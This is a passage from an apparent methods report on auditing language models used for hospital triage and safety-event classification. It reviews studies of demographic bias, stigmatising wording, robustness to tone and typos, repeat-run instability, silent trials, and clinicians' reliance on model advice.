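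The results from the other prompts suggest that the floor was far higher for some models. This table shows flip rates under all four.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore demographics | Name, age and gender hidden | Told to reason step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% | 46.9% |
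| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 13.5% | 46.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.5% | 63.9% |

Removing the name, age and gender and making the pronouns neutral should make the two versions of a pair identical. Nemotron still gave different answers to 63.5% of the pairs, and DeepSeek to 11.9%. Several of the models may be unstable, giving different answers to the same text, in which case many of the differences between their answers under the ordinary prompt have nothing to do with gender. This is a simpler explanation than Young and Matthews's, which is that hiding the details helps some models and not others.

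Random changes would not explain DeepSeek's bias against women, because they would lower the woman's urgency about as often as the man's. The direction of the changes is therefore better evidence of bias than their number.

Hiding the details prevents the model from using them to treat the two versions differently, but it also reduced agreement with the nurses. Weighted kappa fell from 0.60 to 0.58 for Gemini, from 0.54 to 0.45 for DeepSeek and from 0.44 to 0.21 for Nemotron. Some of that drop probably comes from hiding age, which a triage nurse needs to know.

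Young and Matthews also removed the name and gender but kept the age. DeepSeek's ratio was then 1.25, compared with 1.00 when age was hidden too, and they conclude that age accounts for the remaining bias. But the two ratios aren't comparable, because the 1.25 compares a case without name and gender to the original case, while the 1.00 compares two texts that should be identical and would be near 1 however the model treated age.

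A similar problem affects their finding that Gemini's answers flipped more often when only the gender words (19.2%) or only the name (18.5%) changed than when both did (11.7%). They suggest that a matching name and gender stabilise the model's answer. But the single-change tests ran on a different hosting service from the original answers, and that difference could have caused many of the flips.

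Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. Telling the models to judge only by clinical severity cut Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 and left DeepSeek's almost unchanged at 2.12. The flip rates of Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano rose roughly threefold or more.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered agreement with the nurses for all five models. Gemini's kappa dropped to 0.01 because the model put 93% of cases at level 1. Young and Matthews think listing risk factors one at a time led the models to treat each as a reason for urgency. A program that extracted the wrong number from a numbered list of steps would produce a similar result, so a hospital that sees this pattern should read some of the answers before concluding that the reasoning caused it.

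### Details the models were told to ignore

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten open models on 352 real visits to a children's emergency department. They first asked for a triage level based only on the clinical facts, then added one line of context, such as "Requires interpreter at triage" or "Uninsured", and asked again. The prompt listed race, language, insurance, housing and many other subjects as invalid reasons for choosing a level.

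Before looking for bias, the researchers ran each model five times on the same cases. Seven models gave the same answer all five times in every case, but the base version of MedGemma-4B did so in only 4% of cases, so they dropped it. Without this check, they would have recorded its instability as extreme bias.

The other nine models all changed some answers when the added line was about race or language. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

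| Model | Training | Any change | Change of more than one level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General, then triage cases | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | General | 22.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General | 57.7% | 31.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General | 52.8% | 19.7% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | Medical | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| MedGemma-4B, instruction-trained | Medical | 12.6% | 0.0% |
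| MedGemma-27B | Medical | 40.5% | 29.7% |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | Medical | 71.7% | 54.9% |

Neither size nor medical training reliably helped. The larger Qwen model did slightly worse than the smaller one, and some medical models ranked near the top while others ranked near the bottom. Further training on triage cases helped a great deal. On 245 practice cases in the style of the triage handbook, the model trained this way again kept about 96% of its answers, though its training had included similar cases.

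Much of the change in the other models may come from adding any line at all. Adding a line that the patient spoke English changed 19.0% of the general Qwen2.5-7B's answers, mostly to a less urgent level. Adding a line that the patient needed an interpreter changed 25.9%, mostly to a more urgent level. A tester should therefore compare two versions that both have an added line. In that comparison, the model tended to assign a more urgent level when the patient needed an interpreter.

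The direction of the change also differed by subject. "Stable permanent housing" made the same model's answer less urgent in 18% of cases and more urgent in under 1%, while homelessness made it more urgent in 16%. The overall flip rates were almost the same, at 18.8% and 18.2%, so they alone would not have shown this difference.

A model that ignored everything in the added line would get a perfect score on this test, so any test for unwanted changes also needs to check that the model responds to facts that should matter. Aljohani and colleagues added such facts. When the line stated that the child was having a seizure on arrival, the model trained on triage cases chose a more urgent level every time, and the untrained version did so in 86% of cases.

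The largest audit of this kind is *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), by Omar, Soffer and colleagues. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, each in 32 versions, and collected 1.7 million answers. According to Aljohani and colleagues, the models' recommendations differed by race, housing, income and sexual or gender identity without medical justification. Srirag and colleagues summarise the triage result as over-triage of marginalised groups. Over-triage is safer for the individual patient than under-triage, but it can lead to unnecessary treatment.

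### Wording and indirect clues

Patients' records also contain judgements by the staff who wrote them. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes a model's treatment choices. They wrote cases about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, each with a neutral version and versions containing up to 21 stigmatising phrases. A patient who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral version might be described as "insisting" that his pain is 10/10 in a stigmatising one.

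All nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, tended to choose less intensive treatment when the note contained stigmatising language. A single phrase produced a significant shift, and more phrases produced a larger one. Changing the patient's name, age, gender or race had much less effect than changing the wording. Letting a model reason for longer reduced the effect of the wording but didn't remove it, and having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less.

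The study measured treatment, so it doesn't show that the same phrases would change a triage level. Some of the phrases also changed the facts. For example, "about 8–10 pain crises per year" became "in our ED frequently", which is both less precise and less kind. The study is still relevant because the models are recent and safety-event reports contain similar language. A model might treat a fall as less serious if a nurse writes that the patient "refused help and insisted on walking" than if the nurse writes that the patient walked without help.

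UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study of emergency patients that found the same kind of effect and compared the models' choices with what later happened. Philip Jarrett and colleagues paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival at two American hospitals. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. Three open models chose which patient to prioritise, and did much better than chance. The researchers then added a detail to the record and counted how often the choice moved away from the patient who deteriorated.

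*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports the paper's results from 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. A history of frequent emergency visits caused harmful changes with every model at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording always did more harm than neutral wording, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance had no consistent harmful effect.

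Using outcomes is better than only counting flips because it shows which changes made the answer worse. But some pairs of phrases differed in more than tone. For example, the neutral phrase "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" was paired with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which describes a patient with different medical risks. The finding that wording itself does harm would be stronger if it rested only on pairs that stated the same facts.

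A detail in a report can also act as a proxy for a group that the report never names. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) added favourable and unfavourable versions of 32 such details to 220 emergency records. For about three-quarters of the details, GPT-4o mini assigned significantly different average triage levels to the two versions. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of urgency. In the hospital's data, white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same triage level, so the model could favour white patients even when the record didn't mention race.

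This evidence is weak because it comes from one older model and a small set of records. Several phrases also contained more than the detail in question, such as an ambulance arrival "after experiencing delays in obtaining transportation". The mechanism is still plausible, and comparing error rates between real groups can detect it, while a paired test that changes only race cannot.

### When a change in the answer is justified

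Some details that look like social background are clinical information. An ambulance crew may have called ahead because the patient was deteriorating, and a recent hospital stay can make a new fever more worrying, so Aljohani and colleagues left such details out of their overall bias figures. In the hospital group's reports, the need for an interpreter may be part of the event, as when a patient misunderstood the instructions for a medicine. Specialists should remove those reports from the paired test before anyone runs the model.

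Invented names are another weakness, because a first name can suggest age, class and ethnicity as well as gender, so swapping names changes several things at once. EQUITRIAGE added names because the hospital's data had none, but the anonymous safety-event reports a model would read won't contain any either. An added line labelled "Insurance status" is also artificial, because staff usually mention such details in passing. The hospital group should use phrases its own staff write and put them where staff would.

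Good evidence supports the objection that human triage is biased too. In *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to imitate the triage decisions of nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital, using data on more than 150,000 admissions. They changed the patient's gender in each record and used the model to predict the level the nurses would have given. In the model's predictions, the same patient was about 2.1% more likely to get a less urgent level when presented as a woman. They estimate that this would mean more than 200,000 such decisions a year across France.

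The method depends on how well the model imitates the nurses, and some of the bias could come from the model's original training. Guerra-Adames and colleagues designed their method to measure bias in people, but EQUITRIAGE compares its own ratios with the 2.1% as if both measured bias in language models.

If nurses under-triage women, a model with a modest bias might still be an improvement, but a hospital can claim this only if it has measured the nurses' bias and the model's on the same cases. Staff bias can also hide a gap in the model's sensitivity between groups, if the specialists who label the test set underrate the same patients' injuries as the model does. Where possible, these specialists should therefore work from copies of the cases that leave out the patient's language and background.

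### Settling the question about interpreters

The group's first step is to find additional severe reports about patients who needed an interpreter. At 12 a year, five years of reports would contain about 60. If the model still found 75% of them (45 of 60), the 95% interval would be about 62% to 85%, entirely below the model's 92% for other patients. The group should check that old reports resemble new ones and choose in advance which other patient groups to compare.

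The paired test needs fewer new cases because it can use severe reports about any patient. Suppose 95 of the year's 100 severe reports are suitable. A tester writes two versions of each, one mentioning that the patient needed an interpreter and the other that the patient spoke the local language. The model flags 86 of the versions that mention the local language and 78 of those that mention an interpreter. In 10 pairs it flags only the local-language version, and in 2 pairs only the interpreter version.

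If mentioning an interpreter made no difference, 12 changed answers would split 10 to 2 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the model rates harm as less severe when a report mentions the need for an interpreter. The tester should also run each version several times to see how often the answer changes when the report doesn't, and add a plainly severe injury to some non-severe reports to check that the model then classifies them as severe.

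Published results for another model can't replace this test, because the models in these studies differed too much. Even the newest model that Huang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026.

If the paired test shows a bias, the group can either remove mentions of interpreters before the model reads the report or try another model, and then repeat both tests. If the paired test shows no bias, but the gap between real patients remains, the reports probably lack facts. The group could then change its reporting form to make staff record how they learned what the patient felt and whether an interpreter was present.

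The group could also have specialists read all 600 reports about patients who needed an interpreter on the day they arrive, which would take about 50 hours a year. That would catch the three severe reports the model missed, but with about 186 extra false alarms for each one caught, far above the agreed limit of 50. A lower cut-off for these patients' reports might catch some of the three with fewer false alarms for each. The flag would then depend on whether the patient needed an interpreter, so the group would give up counterfactual invariance to bring the two sensitivities closer together.

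## Testing whether irrelevant changes alter the answer

Two nurses who see the same fall may report it differently. One writes four short lines and misspells a drug name, while the other writes half a page and calls the fall "awful". If both reports describe the same harm, the hospital group's model should give them the same label. A robustness test keeps the facts the same and changes the writing, the prompt or the version of the model, whereas the paired test for bias changed a fact about the patient, such as the need for an interpreter.

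### Measuring the background rate

As in the test for bias, the group should first run each report through the model several times without changing the text, to measure how often the label changes.

Models differ in how often their repeat answers give seriously inconsistent triage advice. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared 150 pairs of repeat answers from each of three chatbots and found serious inconsistencies in triage advice in 2 pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 8 for Grok 4.1. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, the three chatbots gave seriously inconsistent triage advice in 1, 2 and 4 of 30 pairs.

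*Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* ran every case ten times per model, because different users may get different advice for the same input. Five runs per report are enough for an average over hundreds of reports, but they can't show that the label for any one report is stable. If the model gives a different label for a report in 10% of runs, all five runs will still agree 59% of the time.

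### Dangerous answers that come and go

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, used repeat runs to compare how models fail. They ran 54 difficult emergency cases from a Chinese hospital through six models three times, at least a day apart. Two emergency physicians scored the diagnosis, next steps and treatment in each answer from 1 to 5. An answer counted as dangerous if any of these three parts scored 2 or less.

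Of the 972 answers, 44 were dangerous. They came from 34 combinations of model and case, and in 31 of these the model gave a dangerous answer in only one or two of its three runs. One patient seemed to have had a stroke but actually had a tear in his aorta, so drugs that prevent clotting could have killed him. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro each reasoned correctly in two runs but recommended these drugs in the third.

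Average scores did not show some of these differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 averaged 13.1 and 12.9 out of 15, but GPT-5.1's scores for the same case varied more than twice as much between runs. GPT-5.1 also gave 12 dangerous answers, compared with Claude's 5, though these counts are too small to show which model is safer.

Liu and colleagues also sorted failures by type, counting any score of 3 or less as a failure. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 both failed 7.6% of the time, but Gemini failed more often when the first findings were misleading, and DeepSeek when the disease was rare. I would not choose a model based on these differences, because each is only two answers. The cases came from one hospital, the prompts were in Chinese, no doctors answered the same cases, and the scores covered diagnosis and treatment, not triage. The result on repeat runs is more useful to the hospital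 group, which should list the severe reports that its model flags in only some runs.

### Changing one thing at a time

Next, the tester writes altered versions of the same reports, each with a single change. If a version has both spelling mistakes and a new tone, the tester can't tell which one changed the label.

| Change | Version for the hospital group | Precaution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling and layout | Add typing errors, extra spaces or capitals | Leave drug names and doses alone |
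| Tone | Make the writer sound upset, or unsure | Leave the description of the injury alone |
| Length | Add two sentences about a busy shift | Add nothing about the patient |
| Order of facts | Move the outcome from the end to the start | Keep the sequence of events clear |
| Missing fields | Delete the ward or the date | If the outcome is deleted, "cannot tell" becomes the right answer |
| Prompt wording | Rephrase the instructions | Keep the definition of "severe" |
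| Model version | Run the old and new versions on the same reports | Keep the prompt and settings |

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested nine such changes on just over 200 messages from cancer patients and Reddit users. Each of four models answered every version three times. A small language model then recorded whether each answer advised self-care at home, a visit to a clinician, or a resource such as a test.

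They subtracted the rate at which answers changed between repeat runs of the original message. The table shows the remainder, in percentage points, for six of the changes to the message.

| Change | Self-care advice: any change | Self-care advice: towards self-care | Visit advice: any change | Visit advice: towards no visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
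| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Extra spaces hardly affected how often the advice about a visit changed, but switches towards "no visit" rose by 4 points. Switches towards a visit presumably became rarer, nearly cancelling out the rise. Overall accuracy did not change, even though the models wrongly withheld care more often. A tester should therefore always report changes towards less urgent answers separately.

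All four models are now old. One of them, Llama 3 8B, also rewrote the messages for tone and read the answers. Clinicians labelled only 80% of the cancer messages and 60% of the Reddit ones.

The order of facts can also affect the answer. When Srirag and colleagues shuffled the turns of their triage conversations, every model's agreement with the reference labels changed. When they moved only the opening complaint to the end, agreement on the full conversation stayed about the same. A tester should therefore try several orders.

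### Asking experts whether the change should matter

A rewrite can accidentally alter the case, so specialists should check every altered report before it is used to test the model. In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, a physician who had not seen the models' answers compared each rewritten case with its source. The physician checked that the facts and the signal of urgency were unchanged, that the case was clinically sound, and that a patient could plausibly have written it.

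Someone who sees both versions side by side may overlook a shift in emphasis, so it is safer to have different specialists label the two versions separately. However, specialists will sometimes disagree even about identical text. The group should therefore have two sets of specialists label some unchanged reports to measure how often this happens.

### Physicians and models on the same rewritten cases

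Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used separate labels of this kind in *Sense and Sensitivity*. Their 1,954 cases came from Reddit, messages from cancer patients and two kinds of examination material. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the cases with the patient's gender swapped or removed. They also used it to make the tone of the Reddit and cancer messages colourful or uncertain, by adding words such as "really" or "maybe" to the patient's description.

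This produced 6,232 scenarios. Five models answered three yes-or-no questions about each: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they should get a test, referral or other resource. Each model ran three times, and its majority answer was used. The runs produced 226,191 responses in total. Ten physicians supplied 7,356 annotations, three for each of about 2,450 scenarios, and none saw two versions of the same case. The reference label for every version of a case was the majority answer of the three physicians who read the original.

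The first column below gives accuracy on the original cases from all the collections. The other two show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the tone became colourful. The second column covers all 223 cases with physicians' labels, and the third covers only those where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. I calculated several of these changes from the published breakdowns and rounded them.

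| | Original cases | Colourful tone, all cases | Colourful tone, physicians' majority unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 90.5% | −5 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −10 | −5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −16 | −15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7% | −5 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −13 | −14 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −4 | 0 |

GPT-4o slightly outscored the physicians on the original cases but lost 10.11 points when the tone changed. The physicians' 90.5% on the original cases is slightly inflated because each was scored against a majority that included their own vote. Physicians who read the rewritten versions did not have this advantage, which may explain part of the 5-point drop in physicians' scores.

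To address the objection that the rewrites changed the cases medically, the last column includes only cases on which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. GPT-4o's loss is about half as large on these cases, while Qwen's is only slightly smaller. Averaged over all four kinds of rewrite, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Qwen 13.0 and DeepSeek 14.2. The physicians' own stability here means little, because the researchers selected the cases for it. The filter may also have removed cases that had not changed medically. Even swapping or removing the patient's gender changed the physicians' majority answer on 10% to 23% of cases, depending on the question, and some of those changes must reflect ordinary disagreement.

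Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to tone than physicians are. That is clearly true of GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek, but Llama's performance fell about as much as the physicians' did.

Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. But some rewrites led models to recommend less care. One cancer patient reported difficulty swallowing and pain for a week. In the uncertain version, the patient described "some difficulty" and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect. The physicians recommended a visit and a test or referral for both versions, but four of the five models dropped both recommendations for the uncertain one.

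The researchers acknowledge several limits. A language model wrote the changes in tone, which cover only a small part of how patients' writing varies. Getting the same yes or no for two versions doesn't prove that they are clinically equivalent, and three yes-or-no questions simplify real care. The study also didn't test clinicians working with a model. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 10-point result doesn't show how large the effect would be in a current model.

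### Changing the prompt

Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, kept the cases fixed and changed the prompt. They wrote 80 cases, 24 of which needed urgent evaluation, for example for a suspected joint infection. They gave GPT-5.2 Instant each case under three different prompts, which described its task as answering a patient, supporting a general physician or supporting an orthopaedic surgeon.

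The model under-triaged 10 of the 24 urgent cases with the patient prompt, 6 with the physician prompt and 3 with the surgeon prompt. It ran only once on each combination of case and prompt, so the study can't separate the effect of the prompt from noise. The gap between 10 and 6 could easily be due to chance, and the evidence for the gap between 10 and 3 is borderline (p = 0.049).

The scoring may also have widened the gap. An answer counted as under-triage if its reassurance might delay care, even when it also called the case urgent. The patient prompt asked for patient-friendly language, which may sound more reassuring. The result still gives the hospital group a good reason to test the wording of its letter-drafting prompt before reusing it for classification.

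Gökmen and colleagues also wrote 20 pairs of cases that differed in one fact that should matter, such as a fever. The model failed to respond properly to 6 pairs, mostly by not raising the urgency when the danger sign appeared. A robustness test needs some pairs like these, as does the paired test for bias.

A model can give consistent answers when a prompt is repeated but change them when the prompt is reworded. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, which isn't about triage, found that repeat answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.93. When the researchers reworded the prompt, the models' patterns of rating correlated at only 0.53 on average.

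### Splitting the excess by direction

Suppose the hospital group tests the model on 500 past reports, including all 100 severe reports from one year and 400 others that sound serious. When the model labels the same text twice, 10 labels change (2%). The tester then makes the tone of the reports more emotional, and specialists confirm that the harm described is the same. On this version, 55 labels differ from the first run (11%), which is 45 more reports, or 9 percentage points, than when the text was identical.

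The next step is to count the reports that lost their flag and those that gained one. As before, "cannot tell" counts as flagged.

| | Flag lost | Flag gained | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat run | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| After the change of tone | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Excess | 35 (7 points) | 10 (2 points) | 45 (9 points) |

Noise alone should remove about as many flags as it adds, and it would produce a split as uneven as 40 to 15 only about once in a thousand tests. The emotional tone is therefore making the model rate harm as less severe.

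The reference labels show which of the changed flags were on severe reports. Suppose 14 of the 40 lost flags and 3 of the 15 gained ones were. If the model originally flagged 90 of the 100 severe reports, it now flags 79. If it originally raised 60 false alarms on the other 400 reports, it loses 26 and gains 12, leaving 46. Accuracy on the 500 reports rises slightly, from 86.0% to 86.6%, even though the model misses 11 more severe reports.

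The subtraction can fail when a model is very unstable. Suppose the model flags a report in 50% of runs on the original version and 90% of runs after the tone changes. An original answer and a changed answer will disagree half the time, but so will two original answers, so the excess is zero even though the tone had a large effect. For unstable reports, the group should run both versions many times and compare how often each is flagged.

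Testers can rerun the same 500 reports whenever the supplier replaces the model. If the old and new versions disagree on 8% of labels, specialists should read the severe reports that the old version flagged and the new one did not, even if the new version scores higher overall.

### Why wording might matter

Many models choose each word partly at random, which explains some of the label changes between repeat runs. Reports near the boundary between two labels probably change label most often, since a slight shift in the model's probabilities is enough to change the answer. The group can check this by seeing whether the reports whose labels change with tone are also the ones whose labels change between repeat runs.

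Most explanations for why tone and layout change a model's answers are untested. Emotional or hesitant writing may have accompanied minor complaints in the training text, so the model may treat the style as evidence about the illness. Typing errors and capitals change how the software splits words into the fragments a model reads, which may make familiar symptoms harder to recognise. Gourabathina suggested to MIT News that the problem may also arise because developers often train and test models on medical exam questions, which are very different from judging how severe a real case is.

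In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), researchers located information about gender inside three open models and found that altering it changed some of the models' clinical predictions, such as a patient's risk of depression. Tone might work in a similar way, but the experiment did not test it.

### What the usual fixes leave unsolved

Fixed templates can remove much of the variation. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 choose one of 314 telephone triage guidelines and answer its yes-or-no questions. Ordinary software then selected the most urgent level for which the model had answered "yes". This method gave the right level for 95% of 566 invented notes, compared with 47% when the model chose the level directly.

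The test favoured the system, because the guidelines' publisher wrote each note to test one of the guideline questions. The developers' company is also a software partner of the guidelines' owner. More importantly, if something isn't in the note, the system counts it as absent. If a nurse leaves a loss of consciousness out of a safety-event report, such a system could label the event "not severe" in every run.

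Telling the model to be careful takes less effort. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* (Esmaeilzadeh, 2025) reports safety incidents in 8.9% of responses with a prompt that put safety first, compared with 16.2% with a plain one. Incidents still occurred with the safety-first prompt, and the evidence is weak because each type of prompt produced only 15 responses.

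Taking the majority label from several runs reduces noise. In the data of Liu and colleagues, 27 of the 34 dangerous combinations of model and case were dangerous in only one of three runs, so a majority vote could have removed those and left 7. But voting also reinforces the answer a model gives most often. If a model flags a severe report in 40% of runs, the majority of three runs will flag it only 35% of the time. The models in *Sense and Sensitivity* lost accuracy when the tone changed, even with a majority vote over three runs. Srirag and colleagues tried a majority of five, and it did not improve any model's triage.

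Training on the task can make a model's answers much more consistent, as it did for the model that Aljohani and colleagues trained on triage cases. The group would need reports labelled by specialists for this, and if those specialists have always underrated falls, the trained model may underrate them too, however the nurse describes them.

All of these fixes can leave a model consistently wrong. Janiszewski and colleagues found that the directly prompted model's errors were systematic, so more runs would not have corrected them. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, results were almost identical across three runs (a correlation of 0.97), but the chatbots chose the right triage level only 53% of the time. MedGemma was the steadiest model in *Sense and Sensitivity* but the least accurate on the original cases. After any fix, the hospital group should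 therefore count how many labels still change and measure sensitivity again on new severe reports.

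## Running the model beside staff and deciding whether to use it

All the tests so far have used old reports, exported and labelled in advance. In a silent trial, the model labels new reports as they arrive, but the software stores the labels where the safety team can't see them, so its specialists work as before. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) gives "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial" as other names for this method.

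Live data can differ unexpectedly from old files. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' kidneys and predicts which children will need surgery for a blockage. On images held back from the original collection, the model scored an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one 90% of the time. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys in late 2020, this fell to 50%, no better than guessing. At the team's chosen cut-off, the model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

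The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. The new patients were also younger, but adjusting for age barely helped. Once the team converted the images, the figure rose to 85%, and a retrained version reached about 91% in a second silent trial. The hospital group would have a similar problem if its live system cut off long reports, and a test on exported files would not reveal it.

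### What to record and for how long

For every new report, the group should store:

- the exact text the model received, with the time, the prompt and the model version;
- the model's full answer, the label the software extracted from it, and any failure to answer;
- the severity the reporter picked from the menu, and when a specialist first opened the report;
- the severity a specialist assigns without seeing the model's label, and the patient details needed to compare groups.

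It should also compare the number of reports staff filed with the number the model received, because a report that never reaches the model produces no error message.

About 2,500 reports arrive in three months, and about 25 of them are severe. Even if the model finds all 25, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its sensitivity, calculated as for the test set, is about 89%. Collecting the 59 severe reports needed to show a sensitivity above 95% would take about seven months. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how a children's hospital in London ran a model that predicts length of stay silently for six months, over 1,052 admissions, and checked the results month by month.

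A shorter trial can still detect a serious drop in sensitivity. If the model's true sensitivity is 90%, it will find 19 or fewer of 25 severe reports only about 3% of the time, so a result that poor would be a good reason to stop and look for a fault.

People must also check reports that the model rated low, because a severe report that the model missed looks like any other unflagged report. A small random sample isn't enough. Suppose the model flags 147 of the 2,500 reports, 23 of them severe, and specialists read 200 of the other 2,353 and find no severe ones. Up to 1.5% of the unflagged reports, or about 35, could still be severe. In that case the model's sensitivity would be only 40%.

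The hospital group can do better with little extra work because its safety team already reads every report within 30 days. The reader can record a severity for each report, and another specialist can reread the reports that the reader called severe, those the model flagged, and a random sample of the rest. An organisation that never reads its low-rated cases has to search them for likely misses, as the group did when it built its test set.

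### Language models on live triage

Few trials of this kind have been published. According to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, the silent phase has received less attention than building models or formal clinical evaluation. The review found huge variation in how researchers run these trials and a lack of clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

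The most detailed results come from *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026), which followed 1,505 children at a children's emergency department in Istanbul over a month in 2025. A nurse assigned each child an Emergency Severity Index level, and a paediatric specialist who didn't know the nurse's level then assigned the reference level. Later the same day, the researchers gave ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 a short summary of each child's complaint, chronic illnesses and vital signs. The models' answers had no effect on care. None of the children was at level 1, so "critical" here means level 2.

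| | Critical children found (of 129) | All children rated too urgent | All children rated not urgent enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurses | 48 (37%) | 12.4% | 34.5% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 107 (83%) | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| Grok 3 | 126 (98%) | 36.3% | 16.6% |

ChatGPT 4o found more than twice as many critical children as the nurses did, with fewer false alarms. However, the comparison may overstate how well the models performed. The researchers excluded cases in which a model gave an unclear answer, which staff could not do in real triage. They also left out trauma patients and children who came by ambulance, and they didn't check whether the specialists agreed with each other.

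Other projects have gone further by running models in live systems. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes how a team at UC San Diego ran a sepsis predictor, which includes a language model, in silent mode in two emergency departments. Physicians then read the charts of patients it had wrongly flagged to judge whether it had been reasonable to suspect an infection at the time. In *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool*, Wang, Keyes and colleagues (2026) tested a model at Stanford that identifies surgical patients who need a hospital physician to share in their care. Clinicians reviewed its recommendations, but the study was unblinded, so knowing the model's answer may have influenced their judgement.

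### When staff can see the label

Once staff see the labels, the hospital has to test the person and the model together. Staff may follow a wrong label or ignore a right one, so the hospital can't calculate their combined performance from their separate scores. Physicians have sent erroneous drafts unedited even with the whole text in front of them, and a one-word label gives staff much less to check.

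Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both kinds of mistake. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 exam-style questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with the sources it cited. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

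Physicians switched to the model's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. The published counts imply that the model alone was right on 87.5% of the same questions, so the physicians would have scored higher by always following it. This doesn't justify removing the physicians, because a hospital needs them most when the model is wrong.

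The physicians were much more likely to follow the model's advice, right or wrong, when they thought a cited source supported it. They then adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but resisted wrong advice in only 35% of decisions (8 of 23), compared with 92% (23 of 25). The samples are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the study doesn't prove that the citations caused the difference. The result is still a reason to be careful about showing specialists the model's explanation next to its label.

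*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another experiment, a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the level they reached without help. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI help improved physicians' diagnoses, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. But physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

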